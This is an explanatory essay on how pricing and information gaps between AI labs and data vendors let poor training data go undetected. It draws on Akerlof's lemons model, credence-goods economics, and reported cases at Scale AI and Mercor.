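# How incentives between AI labs and data vendors can hide quality failures

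## Why a data vendor can hide bad work from an AI lab

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train their models partly on data that people make for that purpose. Much of this data comes from outside firms, called vendors, and the company that buys it is called the client lab. The people who write, rate or correct the data are called annotators, and most are contractors. Vendors deliver finished tasks in batches, and the client lab accepts or rejects each batch as a whole. A delivered task that doesn't meet the lab's written requirements is called a defect.

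Mercor, one of the best-known data vendors, started in 2023 as a recruiting tool and took in $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) takes these figures from The Information, a technology publication that had reported on a Mercor financial document.

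A vendor earns more by delivering more tasks, faster, and keeps more by spending less on each. Spam and unqualified work sell for the same price as good work if the client lab does not notice. The lab may not notice, because it usually sees little of how people made the data.

### What labs buy

Most orders are for demonstrations, preference ratings or rubrics. For a demonstration, an annotator writes a prompt and the answer a good assistant would give, and the lab trains its model to imitate that answer. For a preference rating, the annotator reads two or more model answers to the same prompt and marks the best one. The lab trains a second model on many such ratings to predict which answers people will prefer, then trains the main model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

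A rubric is a list of criteria for one task, each of which a grader can mark as met or unmet. For a company valuation, one criterion might be "states the discount rate". 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long feature on the people who write rubrics, explains the demand for them. Chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still unreliable. Software was the exception, because a computer can run code and report whether it works, so a model can practise against the result. No such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write criteria to use instead.

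A single record can be expensive. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (硅星人Pro, 2026) cites industry sources who say Chinese labs offer 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour in an application, and around 10,000 yuan for a record of a complete piece of work. Ten thousand of the behaviour records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

### One task, from the lab and back

Suppose a lab wants its model to write better financial analyses. It sends a vendor a specification, a price and a deadline. The vendor turns the specification into instructions, splits the order into tasks and looks for people to do them. Some vendors run platforms that pay independent contractors per task, as Scale AI does with Outlier. Others are outsourcing firms with offices and employees, such as Sama, whose staff in Nairobi worked on Meta's AI products until April 2026.

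Either sort of firm may pass part of the order to others. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines, or through shell companies in tax havens. This is proper if the client lab has agreed to it, but if the work reaches people or firms the lab did not approve, it is undeclared subcontracting. Outsiders have trouble counting the intermediaries. Silva, in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, found at least 30 that do data work for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. According to Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*, the large companies usually do not publish which ones they use.

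An annotator who cannot identify the buyer has little reason to build a reputation with it for careful work. A worker called Katya in the 凤凰网 feature lost her marketing work to AI and then joined a Mercor project with several hundred others. For each task, she wrote a question that a user might ask a chatbot, an ideal answer, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed what she had written. Mercor had her install software that monitored her work, but managers spoke only of "the client", and nobody told her what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor soon announced that it had been cancelled.

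The reviewer passes the task, the vendor adds it to a batch, and the batch goes to the client lab with some figures on its quality. Contracts differ, but the usual division of knowledge looks roughly like this:

| Party | What it sees | What it usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Client lab | its own requirements, the finished files, the vendor's quality figures | who wrote each answer, how long it took, how closely anyone reviewed it |
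| Vendor | recruitment records, working time, rejected tasks, its own costs | what the data does to the client lab's model |
| Platform or subcontractor | its own workforce and pay rates | the reasons behind the requirements, sometimes the client lab's name |
| Annotator | the instructions, the clock, her own effort | whose model she is training, and for what use |
| Reviewer | the instructions and the finished answer | how the annotator arrived at it |

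Some client labs see more. At Sama, a worker whom Arends interviewed did everything in Meta's own software, and Meta's tracking recorded bathroom breaks and daily productivity. This gives the lab a lot of information about activity but much weaker information about quality, because the lab can't tell from a log of forty minutes on a task whether the annotator spent them thinking.

The vendor doesn't see everything either, so it can pass on bad work without lying, simply by not checking. Bad work can also start with the client. In bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a freelancer on a project for a leading lab says that the client slashed the time for each task while the workforce tripled, and that workers who ran over were not paid for the task. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States. More than half of those who work to a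 time estimate felt that it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% said they regularly get tasks for which they lack adequate training. A union and an advocacy group ran the survey, and 160 people cannot represent the whole workforce. But these workers know how the work gets done, and the table above shows how little of what they know is passed up the chain.

### Hidden effort and hidden quality

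Economists call the party that orders work the principal and the party that does it the agent. The agent knows more about the work than the principal does. The client lab is a principal and the vendor is its agent. The vendor is also a principal, with annotators as its agents.

Moral hazard arises after a principal and an agent make a deal, when the agent cuts effort because the principal cannot see it. For example, a vendor may skip the second reading of each task, or an annotator may paste the question into a chatbot. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models a common case in which a person has to check labels proposed by an AI model. If the model is right 95 times in 100, an annotator who approves every label without reading it scores 95%. Paying for accuracy then gives annotators very little reason to check, and the paper discusses a result by Bastani and Cachon (2025)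 that sustaining effort this way becomes more expensive as the model improves.

Adverse selection comes earlier, when the buyer chooses a supplier. Poor suppliers crowd out good ones because the buyer cannot tell them apart beforehand. In the classic account, *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof imagined a used-car market in which quality runs evenly from 0 to 2. A car of quality *x* is worth *x* to its owner and 1.5*x* to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold, but only the owner knows *x*. At a price of 1, owners offer only the cars worth 1 or less to them. The average car on sale has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1. Lowering the price does not help, because owners then withdraw the better cars still on offer. At any price *p*, the average quality is *p*/2 and the average car is worth only 0.75*p* to a buyer, so nobody trades.

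Suppose two vendors are competing for a lab's order. One pays for proper review and has to charge for it. The other skips proper review, but its samples and list of experts look just as good. The careless vendor makes more money if it charges the same price, and wins the order if it charges less. The careful vendor can then leave the market or stop reviewing. Akerlof wrote that "dishonest dealings tend to drive honest dealings out of the market", and he counted the lost honest trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what the cheated buyer loses.

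The market for training data has not collapsed, so buyers must have some way to judge quality. Akerlof allowed for this, noting that merchants who can recognise good cars and guarantee them earn a living from that skill. Data vendors present themselves as similar merchants who select people. Mercor, according to bianet, claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. But the client lab then has to judge the vendor, and an acceptance rate is a poor guide to how the accepted people work under time pressure.

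### Goods that stay opaque after the sale

Akerlof's buyer eventually finds out what he has bought. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, described purchases where the buyer may never find out, and named them credence goods. For example, a car owner can tell that his car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace the problem to the seller having expertise that the customer lacks, and to it being cheaper to have one firm both diagnose the fault and repair it. In their model of two competing garages, no equilibrium is free of fraud.

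The term has since split into two meanings, which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) distinguish in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. In the first, as at the garage, the buyer does not know what he needs but can tell whether the remedy worked. In the second, the buyer knows what he wants but cannot tell whether he got it, because the goods have qualities "expensive to judge even after purchase". Their example is tuna from dolphin-friendly boats. Training data mostly fits the second meaning. A lab knows that it asked for analyses by experienced accountants, but an analysis by a student with a chatbot may look much the same.

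A vendor that also designs the work is in a position like a mechanic's. 硅星人Pro describes vendors that have moved on from labelling to building the tasks, the simulated environments and the scoring rules, so the firm that supplies the data also supplies the standard for judging it. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) begins with the folk advice to ask a mechanic for the old part back. A lab that buys written answers has no old part to ask for, but the paper's terms for cheating apply well enough. Supplying generalists' work when the lab needed specialists is undertreatment, and billing a generalist's work at a specialist's rate is overcharging.

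Several things make training data hard to judge. Many tasks have no single right answer. Two competent analysts will value the same company differently, and a lab that objects to one valuation can expect the vendor to defend it as a matter of professional judgement. Even where a test exists, someone has to check the test. When OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks for measuring models, it found real faults in 59.4% of them and stopped using the set, as 硅星人Pro recounts. (The 138 were problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole set is probably lower.)

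Checking answers to hard questions is slow, because a reviewer has to understand the question and work out most of the answer, which is close to doing the task again. A reviewer who reads faster will catch typos but miss a wrong assumption. A lab that checked everything properly would pay for its data nearly twice, and would need to employ the kind of experts it hired the vendor to find.

Labs also see the effects of bad data late. A lab mixes a batch with data from other sources, trains a model for weeks, and gets a slightly better or worse model. If the model handles tax questions badly, the cause may be the new batch, an older one or the training method. The lab can find out with an ablation, which means training with the batch, training again without it, and comparing the results. 硅星人Pro reports that labs have started to do this, and have blacklisted vendors after finding their data in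 disorder. But ablations are expensive because they require extra training, and they only measure the batch as a whole. A batch in which a fifth of the tasks are junk may still improve the model and pass.

Competition between vendors and concern for reputation may not prevent this. Dulleck and colleagues tested both in an experiment with 936 people who played buyers and sellers of a credence good. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but sellers who were free to deliver insufficient quality frequently did so. Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds changed little. Liability, a rule that obliged sellers to deliver sufficient quality, had a larger effect. Buyers learned after each purchase whether it had solved their problem, which is more than a client lab usually learns, so reputation should have worked better in the experiment than it does in the data trade. But these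 were short games between strangers, and a large vendor that depends on a few labs has more to lose.

### When hiding pays

A vendor gains by skipping a safeguard and hiding the omission when the money saved (*s*) is greater than the probability that the client lab finds out (*p*) multiplied by the vendor's loss if it does (*L*), or *s* > *p* × *L*.

For example, a vendor might sell a batch for $500,000 that would cost it $80,000 to review properly. If the client lab catches the vendor, it gets a full refund, so *L* is $500,000. With a 10% chance of detection, the vendor's expected loss is $50,000, so it makes more money by skipping the review and hiding bad work. Honest review becomes the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 16%, which is $80,000 divided by $500,000. At 20%, for instance, the expected loss is $100,000. Over ten such batches, a vendor that never reviews saves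 $800,000. It can expect to refund one batch at 10% detection, which leaves it $300,000 ahead, and two at 20%, which leaves it $200,000 behind.

Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to an account relayed by 茄子. At that margin, a $500,000 batch leaves $165,000 in gross profit. If the $80,000 review counts as a direct cost, skipping it would raise that profit by almost half. This comparison illustrates the size of the saving and is not evidence of how Mercor behaves.

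A lab can easily end up with a 10% chance of detection without being careless. To hold a vendor responsible for bad work, the lab has to inspect the batch, recognise the weak work, and establish that it breaches the agreement. If the lab looks closely at half of its batches, spots the problem in half of those, and can prove a breach 40% of the time, the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. A breach is harder to prove when nobody has written down what good work is, and vague quality standards are among the complaints that 硅星人Pro collected in the industry.

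A vendor caught delivering bad work can lose more than the refund. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, analysed how the threat of ending a business relationship can hold a seller to a quality that no court could measure. If a vendor expects years of orders from the same lab, *L* includes the profit from those orders, and the 16% threshold falls. The threshold can rise if the contract refunds only the tasks the lab can prove defective. In either case, the vendor's expected loss is *p* times *L*, so even a very large penalty does not deter a vendor that is sure it will not be caught.

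The calculation assumes that the vendor knows *p* and acts only on expected profit. Real vendors have to guess *p*, and many would do the review anyway out of pride or habit. The calculation also treats cheating as all or nothing, which is probably the more misleading simplification. A vendor that skips a quarter of the review saves $20,000 and makes the batch only a little worse. The client lab may then have a 2% chance of noticing, which makes the vendor's expected loss $10,000. So even if the lab would catch a wholly unreviewed batch one time in five, often enough to deter the vendor from skipping the whole review, the vendor can still profit from skipping part of it.

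## What has been reported about vendors and frontier labs

Most of what outsiders know about bad work at data vendors comes from journalists who obtained internal documents or talked to former staff. These sources can describe what annotators submitted and how managers reacted, but they contain much less information about the finished batches, and the client labs have mostly declined to comment. It is therefore worth asking in each case whether the bad work reached the client lab and whether anyone told the lab about it.

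### Scale AI's "Bulba Experts"

Scale AI was the leading data vendor until the middle of 2025, and Google was its largest customer. In June 2025, Blum's *Scale AI's efforts to train Google's Gemini were flooded with "spammy behavior"*, published in the business magazine Inc., reported that unqualified contractors had swamped part of Scale's work on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. The report drew on internal Scale documents and interviews with former contractors. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* retells the findings for the technology site Futurism in a mocking tone, but includes the quotations and Scale's reply.

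Scale was supposed to staff the programme, called Bulba Experts, with authorities in the relevant fields. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors filled it with what the documents called spam: "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". (Landymore gives the period as 11 months, but the dates span more than a year.) The contributors were independent contractors from Remotasks and Outlier, two platforms Scale owns.

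A former queue manager at Remotasks, who reviewed and approved contributors' work, told Inc. that clients would ask for people with certain degrees and that nobody verified them. "There were no background checks whatsoever," the manager said. The team that assigned contractors to projects once sent the manager 800 spammers, who spammed every task, and there were too few staff to track them down. A former contributor said that Scale hired "everybody who could breathe" and that people made a lot of money.

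In many cases Scale paid the spammers, according to the former contractors. Some of those it caught came back by using a VPN, which makes an internet connection appear to come from somewhere else. Accounts may also be bought and sold. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an online trade in European worker accounts, in which one post was illustrated with an Outlier dashboard.

Scale tried to stop the spam. It told supervisors to run entries through ZeroGPT, a tool meant to detect text from ChatGPT, and memos called for refusing or removing contributors from particular countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Banning a whole country also shuts out its careful workers, and a spammer can get around the ban with a VPN. In March 2024, towards the end of the Bulba period, Remotasks closed in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. According to Infobae's *Las plataformas que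 entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026), which summarises an essay by the Yale researcher Julián Posada, Scale attributed the closures to stronger security protocols. The closures may have been related to the spam, but neither account makes the connection.

Scale rejected Inc.'s story as full of inaccuracies. Its spokesperson said the documents showed "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". By this account, the spam cost Scale money but never reached Google.

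The reply and the documents can both be largely right, because even a filter that works well lets some spam through. Suppose, using invented numbers, that contractors submit 10,000 tasks, of which 3,000 are spam, and reviewers catch 90% of the spam without rejecting any honest work. They miss 300 spam tasks, which make up about 4% of the 7,300 tasks the vendor delivers. If 6,000 of the 10,000 are spam, the same reviewers miss 600, or 13% of the 4,600 delivered. When a queue manager complains of too few reviewers, the catch rate has probably fallen as spam increased, which would push the share in the second case above 13%.

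HackerNoon's *Meta's $14B Bet on Scale AI Backfires, Triggers AI Trust Crisis* quotes project logs on contractors who submitted "transparently shoddy work that managed to evade detection", which counts against Scale's reply. Someone at Scale must have detected the work eventually to write that. If a later check at Scale caught it before delivery, the safeguards worked, only slowly, but if it was caught after delivery, the spokesperson's statement is wrong.

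Payments to spammers do not show whether their work reached clients, because a vendor can pay a contractor on submission and discard the task a week later. However, a vendor that has already paid has a reason to keep the task. Reuters reported in June 2025 that a single annotation could cost a client as much as $100. If the vendor has paid a spammer $60 for such a task, replacing it means paying someone else another $60, while delivering it costs nothing unless the client notices.

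Accounts from anonymous former staff make it fairly clear that a great deal of spam came into the Bulba programme, though such sources are open to doubt. Scale disputes the story as a whole, but it concedes there was some spam by saying that it removed it. How much reached Google is unknown. There is no published account of Scale warning Google, and if Scale's version is right, there would have been little to warn it about. Landymore wonders whether the spam explains the mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but he has no evidence for this, and the mistakes could have many other causes.

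### Why Google left

In the same month, Google planned to cut ties with Scale after learning that Meta was taking a 49% stake in the vendor, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025). Client labs often share proprietary data and unreleased products with their vendors, and Google did not want a competitor to learn its plans that way. The reporting attributes the split to this concern rather than to the spam. Microsoft was also backing away, and one source said that Elon Musk's xAI wanted to leave.

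Google's spending suggests that spam had not damaged its relationship with Scale much. Google paid Scale about $150 million in 2024, roughly 17% of Scale's $870 million revenue, and before the Meta deal it had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, the year after the Bulba episode ended. A client that knew it had received a lot of gibberish would be unlikely to plan such an increase, but a client might do so if it hadn't recognised the gibberish or if the vendor really had removed it.

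Google had also been trying to spread its orders among more vendors for over a year, since about the spring of 2024, when the Bulba period ended. This could reflect dissatisfaction or ordinary caution about depending on one supplier. Reuters' sources did not give a reason.

Rival vendors encouraged the view that ownership was the problem. Garrett Lord, the chief executive of Handshake, told TIME that labs did not want other labs to find out what data they used, and that demand for his company's services had "tripled overnight" (Perrigo, 2025, *How Meta’s $14 Billion Scale AI Investment Upended the AI Data Industry*). Turing, another competitor, claimed $50 million in new potential contracts within two weeks. Both companies gained from Scale's trouble. Scale told TIME that smaller competitors were spreading false claims and that it protected customer data as before.

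The departure also suggests how large *L*, a vendor's loss if the client finds out, can be. Google was prepared to take away some $200 million of orders at once, and two of Reuters' sources said that the structure of labelling contracts would let it move its work quickly. So Scale had a lot to lose from delivering bad work during the Bulba period. Whether that threat had much effect on Scale depends on *p*, the chance of being caught. Meta's stake was public news, but the spam became public only 14 months after it was supposed to have ended, when someone gave documents to a journalist.

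### What OpenAI and Meta thought of Scale's data

OpenAI stopped using Scale at around the same time, and its reason did concern the data. Its spokesperson told Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, that OpenAI had been winding down the work before Meta invested, because it had found over the previous six to twelve months that it needed more data expertise than Scale could provide. Scale accounted for only a small part of OpenAI's data needs, and a person familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had come to rely more on other vendors, including Mercor.

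The spokesperson's statement is a client lab's on-the-record judgement of a vendor it had used, but it falls well short of an accusation. A vendor can deliver what it promised and still lack the specialists for a new kind of order, and OpenAI had moved on to models that reason through hard problems. OpenAI's public messages were also inconsistent, since its finance chief had said days earlier that the company would continue to work with Scale.

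Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI unit. Soon afterwards, *Cracks are forming in Meta's partnership with Scale AI* (TechCrunch, 2025) cited several unnamed people who said that researchers in that unit thought Scale's data was low quality and preferred to work with Surge and Mercor. A Meta spokesperson disputed that there were quality problems.

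In this case the alleged bad work did reach a client lab, and the lab's own researchers, not the vendor, raised the complaint. They were better placed than most buyers to judge, since they could train on data from several vendors and compare the results. But "low quality" could mean spam, tasks too easy to teach a strong model anything, or instructions that the researchers would have written differently. The complaint is also anonymous, and Meta, with its 49% stake in the vendor, had an obvious interest in denying it.

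Working conditions at Scale may have made matters worse that summer. Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting* drew on internal correspondence and on five current and former contractors, who described pay cuts and long unpaid training sessions for new projects. More people were leaving the platform. The annotators who can most easily find other work tend to leave first, so a pay cut can lower quality even if the quality checks stay the same. It is a guess that this happened at Scale, since the contractors discussed their pay and not the data.

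In Business Insider's *Scale AI lost its focus on product, says Mercor's CEO*, Scale described its data quality metrics as "at record highs". It was responding to criticism from Brendan Foody, who runs its competitor Mercor. Mercor claimed to pay an average of $95 an hour, against roughly $30 at Scale and Surge. On their websites, Mercor listed $90 to $110 for experts in science and engineering, and Scale listed $30 to $50. Higher pay should attract better-qualified people, but it does not show that they worked carefully, and a client lab could not learn from either company's figures how many defects were in its last batch.

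### Lists of suspected cheaters

In June 2025 Business Insider also found that Scale had kept project documents in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. One spreadsheet sorted dozens of workers into those who did high-quality work and those Scale suspected of cheating. Another document listed hundreds of workers' email addresses under a title about moving cheaters. Scale said it was investigating and had stopped its staff from sharing documents publicly. Its response addressed the leak, which was the article's main subject, but not the suspected cheating.

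The lists are good evidence that Scale looked for cheats and found people it suspected, but the amount of cheating is hard to infer from them, because a vendor that never checks has no list. They also don't show whether Scale withdrew a listed person's earlier work, or told the client lab which of the tasks it had already accepted came from that person, which is what a buyer would most want to know. If a vendor removes an annotator for cheating in June, the tasks he completed in April and May stay in the lab's training data unless somebody finds and removes them.

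Another of the sheets named nearly 1,000 contractors whom Scale had banned by mistake. A vendor that bans hundreds of honest workers has to replace them quickly, perhaps with people it has checked less carefully. Other firms also remove people they suspect. In September 2026, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* reported that contractors on OpenAI projects had been dismissed for using AI tools.

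### The manager of Mercor's Anthropic account

At Mercor, the reported misconduct was by an employee of the vendor. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (April 2026) describes a staff meeting where Foody showed a slide with the single word "fraud" and said Mercor had fired an employee who had embezzled company money. Four people familiar with the meeting confirmed this to Forbes.

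Foody did not name the employee. Forbes found that he was an early hire who managed the account of Anthropic, one of Mercor's most important clients. Several former employees said that he had signed up his father and brother as "experts" and that their bonuses came to hundreds of thousands of dollars. A colleague reported him in late December 2025. According to two sources, this followed the discovery that Mercor had paid contractors on several Anthropic projects more than it billed Anthropic. The sources also said that Anthropic did not know about the incident. Anthropic and the former manager declined to comment. Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, said that the company had recovered the money and that the incident had not cost customers anything.

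A month later, Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor* gave a different account from a former employee familiar with the events. The manager, who was 23, was running a project that needed computer scientists with doctoral-level expertise. His father was the only such expert he knew, so his father did most of the project. Mercor had no payroll system that could pay contractors daily, so the manager often paid them through Venmo, a payment app, and recorded the payments as "special bonuses". The former employee said this went on for most of 2025 and that most of the early staff knew and joked about it. Hagberg said the founders did not know about the practice.

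Both versions come from anonymous former employees, some of whom may hold grudges. In both, the father received money as an expert on Anthropic work and Mercor recorded the payments as bonuses, but the versions differ on whether he earned the money. If he did most of the project, at least some of the payments were wages mislabeled as bonuses. Mercor's decision to treat the payments as fraud and recover them suggests he did not earn the money, though a company might do the same if its records were merely disorganized.

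For Anthropic, the data it received matters more. None of the former employees claims that the data was bad, and the father may have been a very good computer scientist. But a lab that orders work from a group of experts usually wants several people's judgement. If one person writes most of the answers, his habits and blind spots affect the whole batch, and a reviewer won't notice this from any single answer. Mercor's assurance that customers lost no money does not address this problem. Forbes reported that Mercor had known since late December and that, as far as its sources knew, nobody had told the client.

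Mercor found the problem because its own accounts did not add up. That check works only when the payments are large enough to exceed the client's bill. Suppose Mercor bills a lab $200,000 for a project and pays out $130,000, including $50,000 to a manager's relatives for work they did not do. The project still shows a $70,000 profit, so nobody has a reason to look at it. The client lab cannot run this check because it does not see what the vendor pays.

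The manager's position made the case harder for Anthropic to detect. He recruited the experts and arranged their pay, and as lead manager on the account he was probably also the person Anthropic would have asked about the project. Other staff could have spoken to Anthropic, but they had little time to look into each other's projects. Former employees told Gazetteer SF that some teams stayed at their desks until 2 a.m. to meet unrealistic deadlines, and one said that until late 2025 Mercor had no policies on authorising expenses or payments. Mercor responded that it had improved its processes as it grew. It had a little over 200 employees and had recruited some 50,000 experts, though not all of them worked at once. Forbes' sources also raised the suspicion that North Korean operatives had worked for Mercor with stolen credentials, which would be a more serious failure of identity checks.

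### Breaches and lawsuits

The affair does not appear to have hurt Mercor's sales. 茄子 reports that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier, and that by June it was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year. Meta did pause its contracts with Mercor that spring, but over a security breach involving an attack on software that Mercor used. In June Mercor (2026) announced that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us over the last few months". This appears to conflict with 茄子's report in July that Meta had still not resumed its contracts, unless Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

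The clients that publicly withdrew from Scale and Mercor were mainly worried about their secrets. This may reflect what gets reported as much as what labs care about. A client that sends a vendor fewer orders because the last few batches were poor has no reason to announce it, and OpenAI did something close to this with Scale for months before it confirmed its decision to withdraw.

Courts have not yet supplied the missing evidence about data quality. Workers brought the two suits that Infobae described in November 2026, and both concern pay. In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, Scale and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses, while denying that they broke the law. A San Francisco judge gave the settlement preliminary approval but had not made a final ruling by 17 November. Courts usually don't examine the evidence in public when a case settles,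 so this one is unlikely to show how Scale's contractors did their work.

*White v. Mercor*, in Texas, may be more informative. The plaintiffs allege that Mercor misclassified lawyers, doctors and engineers as independent contractors, monitored their screens with a program called Insightful, and deducted hours before paying them. If so, Mercor has detailed records of how long people spent on tasks and what they had open. A client lab that suspected a batch was careless or machine-written would want to see those records.

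## Setting the price, the deadline and the penalties

How to interpret a record of working time depends on what the client lab agreed to buy. If somebody rushes through a one-hour task in forty minutes, the lab saves money if it is paying by the hour, but the vendor keeps the difference if the lab is paying per finished task. The lab and the vendor agree on the form of pricing, the deadline and the penalties before work starts. These terms largely determine how much the vendor saves by skipping a safeguard (*s*) and how much it loses if the lab finds out (*L*).

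### Five ways to pay

Suppose a task takes a careful specialist 60 minutes, including 20 minutes of checking her own work. The vendor pays her $90 an hour and charges the lab $135, so she receives two-thirds of the bill. At Mercor, contractors take home 60% to 70% of billings, according to The Next Web's *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation*. The lab could pay $135 per task, $135 per hour, or the vendor's cost plus a 50% margin. On a careful task, the vendor makes $45 before overheads under any of these contracts. Its profit changes when it does something else:

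| What the vendor does | $135 per task | $135 per hour | Cost plus 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work: 60 minutes at $90 an hour | $45 | $45 | $45 |
| Skips the checking: 40 minutes at $90 | $75 | $30 | $30 |
| Lets the task drag on: 90 minutes at $90 | $0 | $67.50 | $67.50 |
| Uses a cheaper person: 60 minutes at $60 | $75 | $75 | $30 |

Paying per task rewards vendors for working quickly and using cheap labour. The lab knows its costs in advance and doesn't pay more if the work is slow, but the vendor can raise its profit by two-thirds by skipping the part of the work whose absence the lab is least likely to notice. Per-task pricing suits short tasks that a reviewer can judge by reading them.

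Pricing by the hour removes the reason to rush, but the vendor earns more when tasks drag on and when it replaces a specialist with someone cheaper at the same billing rate. Labs that pay by the hour also want proof of the hours worked, so vendors install software that takes screenshots and counts keystrokes. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter for gig workers, describes someone who lost six hours' pay on a finished project because the screenshots showed too little typing during a task that was mostly reading. This is a single anecdote, but a worker would probably respond by typing more and reading less on the next task.

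Under cost plus margin, the vendor passes on what it paid and adds a percentage. It no longer gains by hiring cheaper people, which helps a lab that needs scarce specialists. However, each extra dollar of cost earns the vendor fifty cents, which gives it a reason to pad its costs. Mercor reportedly noticed the bonuses on its Anthropic account because it had paid out more than it billed. Under a cost-plus contract, Mercor could have billed the client for the bonuses with a margin on top, and there would have been no shortfall to notice. A fixed fee of $45 per task on top of cost would remove the reason to pad, since the vendor's profit would be $45 in every row of the table. But the vendor would then have no reason to care how long the task took, and the lab would need the right to inspect its costs.

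Some contracts pay only for accepted tasks. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, describes this as normal on crowdwork platforms, where workers are paid for a task only if the client rates it positively. In the example, the vendor loses the $60 it paid for 40 minutes of work when the lab refuses a task. Skipping the checking is still more profitable unless the lab refuses more than 22% of the unchecked tasks, because 22% of the $135 price is about the $30 that the vendor saves. If the lab also refuses 10% of careful tasks by mistake, it has to refuse more than 32% of the unchecked ones. A strict reviewer who can't tell careful from careless work therefore gives the vendor no reason to check. Paying only for accepted tasks also encourages work that pleases a reviewer, such as longer and more confident answers, and it tempts the lab to refuse good work and keep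 the data.

Under a fixed milestone, the lab pays the vendor a set sum for finishing a stage, such as $135,000 for 1,000 tasks by the end of the month. This is similar to a price per task with a deadline, and the vendor has little reason to do anything that the definition of "finished" leaves out. Fixed milestones work best when the lab can define "finished" exactly, as with a simulated software environment that has to pass a set of tests.

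Each form leaves signs in the records, though most of them can have an innocent cause:

| Price form | Possible sign of trouble | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Per task | Working times far below those of the lab's own staff on the same tasks | The annotators have had more practice |
| Per hour | Working times bunched just under the limit | The limit is close to the time the task needs |
| Per accepted task | Fewer refusals, but no improvement when the lab rereads accepted work | The second reader is stricter |
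| Cost plus margin | A few people earning far more than the rest | Very few people have the skill |
| Fixed milestone | Deliveries crowded before the date, with the later tasks shorter | Reviewers released finished work together |

Without the vendor's help, the lab can see only deliveries and refusals. To see working times and payments, it needs a clause in the contract, which will be easier to get before signing.

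### Cuts in pay and time

In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen, which had more than 5,000 people working on it at its peak. It then offered the contractors work on a project called Nova for $16 an hour, $5 less than on Musen. One contractor told Business Insider that the tasks were the same (*An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*). *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts* (Ngo, 2025) dates the announcement to 11 November. Mercor called the information inaccurate without saying which part, and said it had always described the work as temporary.

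The cut probably wasn't a response to bad work, because a contractor recalled managers stressing how happy the client was. It is unclear who gained from it. If Meta was paying, say, $32 an hour before and after the cut, Mercor's share rose from $11 to $16, which would be worth $500,000 a week with 5,000 people working 20 hours each. If Meta had asked for a lower price, Meta gained the saving. Meta declined to comment. A lab that pays by the hour may not hear of a pay cut like this one, so it should ask what the annotators earn and set a minimum rate in the contract.

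People who accept a pay cut often have no other work available. A contractor on the new project said most of the people on it would have liked to boycott it but couldn't afford to. Some of them may be excellent at the work, and there is no published comparison of the quality of Musen's data and Nova's. But a lab that chose its vendor for its selective recruitment has reason to worry when the people with alternatives leave.

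Musen may be part of a wider pattern. According to Infobae, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 platform workers, and almost all described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. They were not a random sample, and workers with grievances are more likely to talk to a journalist.

The client lab sometimes shortens the time, as it did for the freelancer in Bianet. She had been billing 20 hours a week. After the project took on more people, others claimed new tasks within seconds, and she billed three hours in total over her last two weeks. The work went to those who opened tasks fastest, and neither waiting nor reading the guidelines was paid. Team leaders rarely answered questions about faulty tasks or changing guidelines.

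A time limit with no pay for overruns turns an hourly rate into a price per task. At $90 an hour with a 40-minute limit, the specialist gets $60 per task however long she takes. She earns $60 an hour if she does the full hour of careful work, and $90 an hour if she skips the checking and finishes in 40 minutes. The lab believes it is paying for her time, but she has the same reason to hurry as someone paid per task.

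A lab can set a sensible time limit by having its own experts complete perhaps thirty tasks, including the checking. It should then choose a time that most of the experts can meet. If it chooses the median time, about half of the tasks done carefully will overrun.

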